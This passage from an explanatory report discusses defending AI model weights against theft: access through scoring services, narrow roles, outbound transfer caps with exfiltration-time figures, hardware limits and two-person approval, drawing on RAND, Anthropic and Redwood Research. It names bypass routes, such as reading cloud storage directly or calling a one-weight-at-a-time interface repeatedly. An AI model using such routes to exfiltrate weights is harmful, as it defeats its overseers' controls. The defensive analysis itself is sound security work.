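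Other research does need the weights. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally requires full access to them, according to a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, who disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

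A thief who steals a job's credential can still access that job's model, and the fraud model may be all the thief wants. The bank's best response is to stop giving the model file to jobs that need only the model's output. RAND recommends that even authorised users work with weights through software that makes copying difficult, such as a service that takes in text and returns only the model's output.

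The bank's scoring service already works much like this. The evaluation job could use that service, or a separate copy, instead of reading the model's file. The scientist could do the same, because her Monday test needs only the scores.

Even with this arrangement, a training job that updates an existing model has to read its weights. Someone could also use the scores to train an imitation, so the bank would need to limit the number of queries. RAND warns against interfaces that look safe but aren't, such as a function that returns one weight at a time, because a thief can call it repeatedly until they have all the weights.

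Narrow permissions also take time to maintain. If the bank had a role for each of its 120 models, and each role needed two 20-minute corrections a year, the work would take 80 hours a year. Broken jobs may be a bigger problem. When the nightly retraining fails because its role lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to grant a broad one, which may then stay in place for years. The pipeline's settings already name the dataset and model that each job uses, so the bank could generate the roles from those settings.

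More roles can even cause more false alarms. A scientist with one role would rarely trigger Elastic's rule for unusual role-passing, but one who used a different role for each model might trigger it every week.

### Limits on outbound transfer

A transfer limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Because it slows every transfer, it doesn't require a baseline of normal activity or a judgement about anyone's intent. The more data a thief wants, the longer the limit delays the theft.

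| Amount of data | At 100 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 116 days | 285 years |
| 250 gigabytes | 42 minutes | 29 days | 71 years |
| 100 megabytes | 1 second | 17 minutes | 10 days |

RAND gives the slowest rate as an example for a server on which authorised researchers can run any program on the weights. RAND thinks this rate could be enough for an individual researcher, because a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. It also suggests keeping the total output of such a system below 1% of the size of the weights per year.

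RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits don't work well together for a one-terabyte model, because 50 researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of the model. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take the whole model, so the quota protects much better against a single stolen credential than against many.

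A thief may also need less data than the original file contains. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with four, which would shrink a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes. Part of a model may be useful too, so RAND advises companies setting a transfer limit to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about transfer limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. RAND adds that the limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

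The bank already has this problem, because its fraud model might be only 100 megabytes. The bank would have to limit outbound traffic to ten bytes a second to make stealing the model take 116 days. Blocking most outbound traffic from its training machines would work better. Those machines fetch software packages from outside, but the bank could keep approved packages on its own server.

Caps and blocks work only on the routes they cover. If the thief uses the scientist's token from home, the cloud provider's storage service sends the model straight to the thief without going through the bank's network. A cap on that network therefore helps only if the bank also refuses reads from outside it. The bank must also prevent copying to other customers' storage on the same cloud platform, which is the route the intruder took in Mandiant's case of the stolen cloud keys.

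Transfer limits do little to protect ideas. RAND points out in a later report that insights into how to build models are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Ding uploaded documents of this kind from Google, and a transfer limit low enough to stop him would also have stopped ordinary email.

### How AI companies use transfer limits

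Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's first limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and did not publish the rates. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025.

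Anthropic also monitors for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. This monitoring does require judging what is normal. In a shorter announcement, the company says that setting the limits forced it to understand how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Unlike the bank, a company that sells access to a model can't set the cap below the amount of text its customers have to receive, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out. The paper estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay a theft by about one day. If the company compressed the text before sending it, it could set a lower cap.

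The one-day estimate is rough and assumes the thief can use the entire allowance. Customers would then get no answers, so the company would notice almost immediately. A thief who could use only a tenth of the allowance without attracting attention would need ten days.

Redwood Research's earlier *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly argues that even if a strict cap proves impractical, a thief still has to take over a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth. It also predicts that the total lifetime output of a company's most powerful model will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. A one-terabyte model that outputs a terabyte a day would produce 365 times its own size in a year, which is consistent with that prediction.

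An attacker who controls the company's software might raise a limit that the software enforces. To protect against leading state-backed groups, RAND therefore recommends hardware limits, such as cables that can carry only a certain amount of data. All the connections together should carry no more data in a year than perhaps 5% of the size of the weights.

It is unclear how far companies have got with such measures. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI companies are finishing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving towards the third, but acknowledges that the companies don't publish this information. RAND introduces output limits at the third level and hardware limits at the fourth.

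### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's 2025 report also describes how its employees get access to weights. They must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. RAND recommends stricter rules for copying a full set of weights, in which several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each copy.

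The bank could require a second person to approve every model export. Each request would name the model, the destination and the reason, and approval would release a credential that works only for that export. A thief with the scientist's token would then also need to deceive her colleague, who could call her to check the request before approving it.

The approval has to control access to the model file itself. If it controls only the export function, a thief whose token grants read access to the storage location can download the model from there without approval. RAND similarly warns that a second person's approval of changes to sensitive code is useless if somebody can force a change through or reach the files another way.

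Approvers can also become careless. If the scientist requests the fraud model every Monday, her colleague may soon approve without looking, and a thief who requested it on a Monday for a "weekly test" might well succeed. If she tested the model through the scoring service, exports would be rare enough for her colleague to check each request properly. Scheduled jobs can't wait for a person every night, so the bank would have to review changes to their code and permissions instead.

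Requiring approval gives less protection against an employee who has a good reason to ask. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who can request temporary access to the systems that process weights. The bank's scientist would belong to that group. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy keeps the earlier protections and also requires security against insider threats. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still lists theft prevention among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly.
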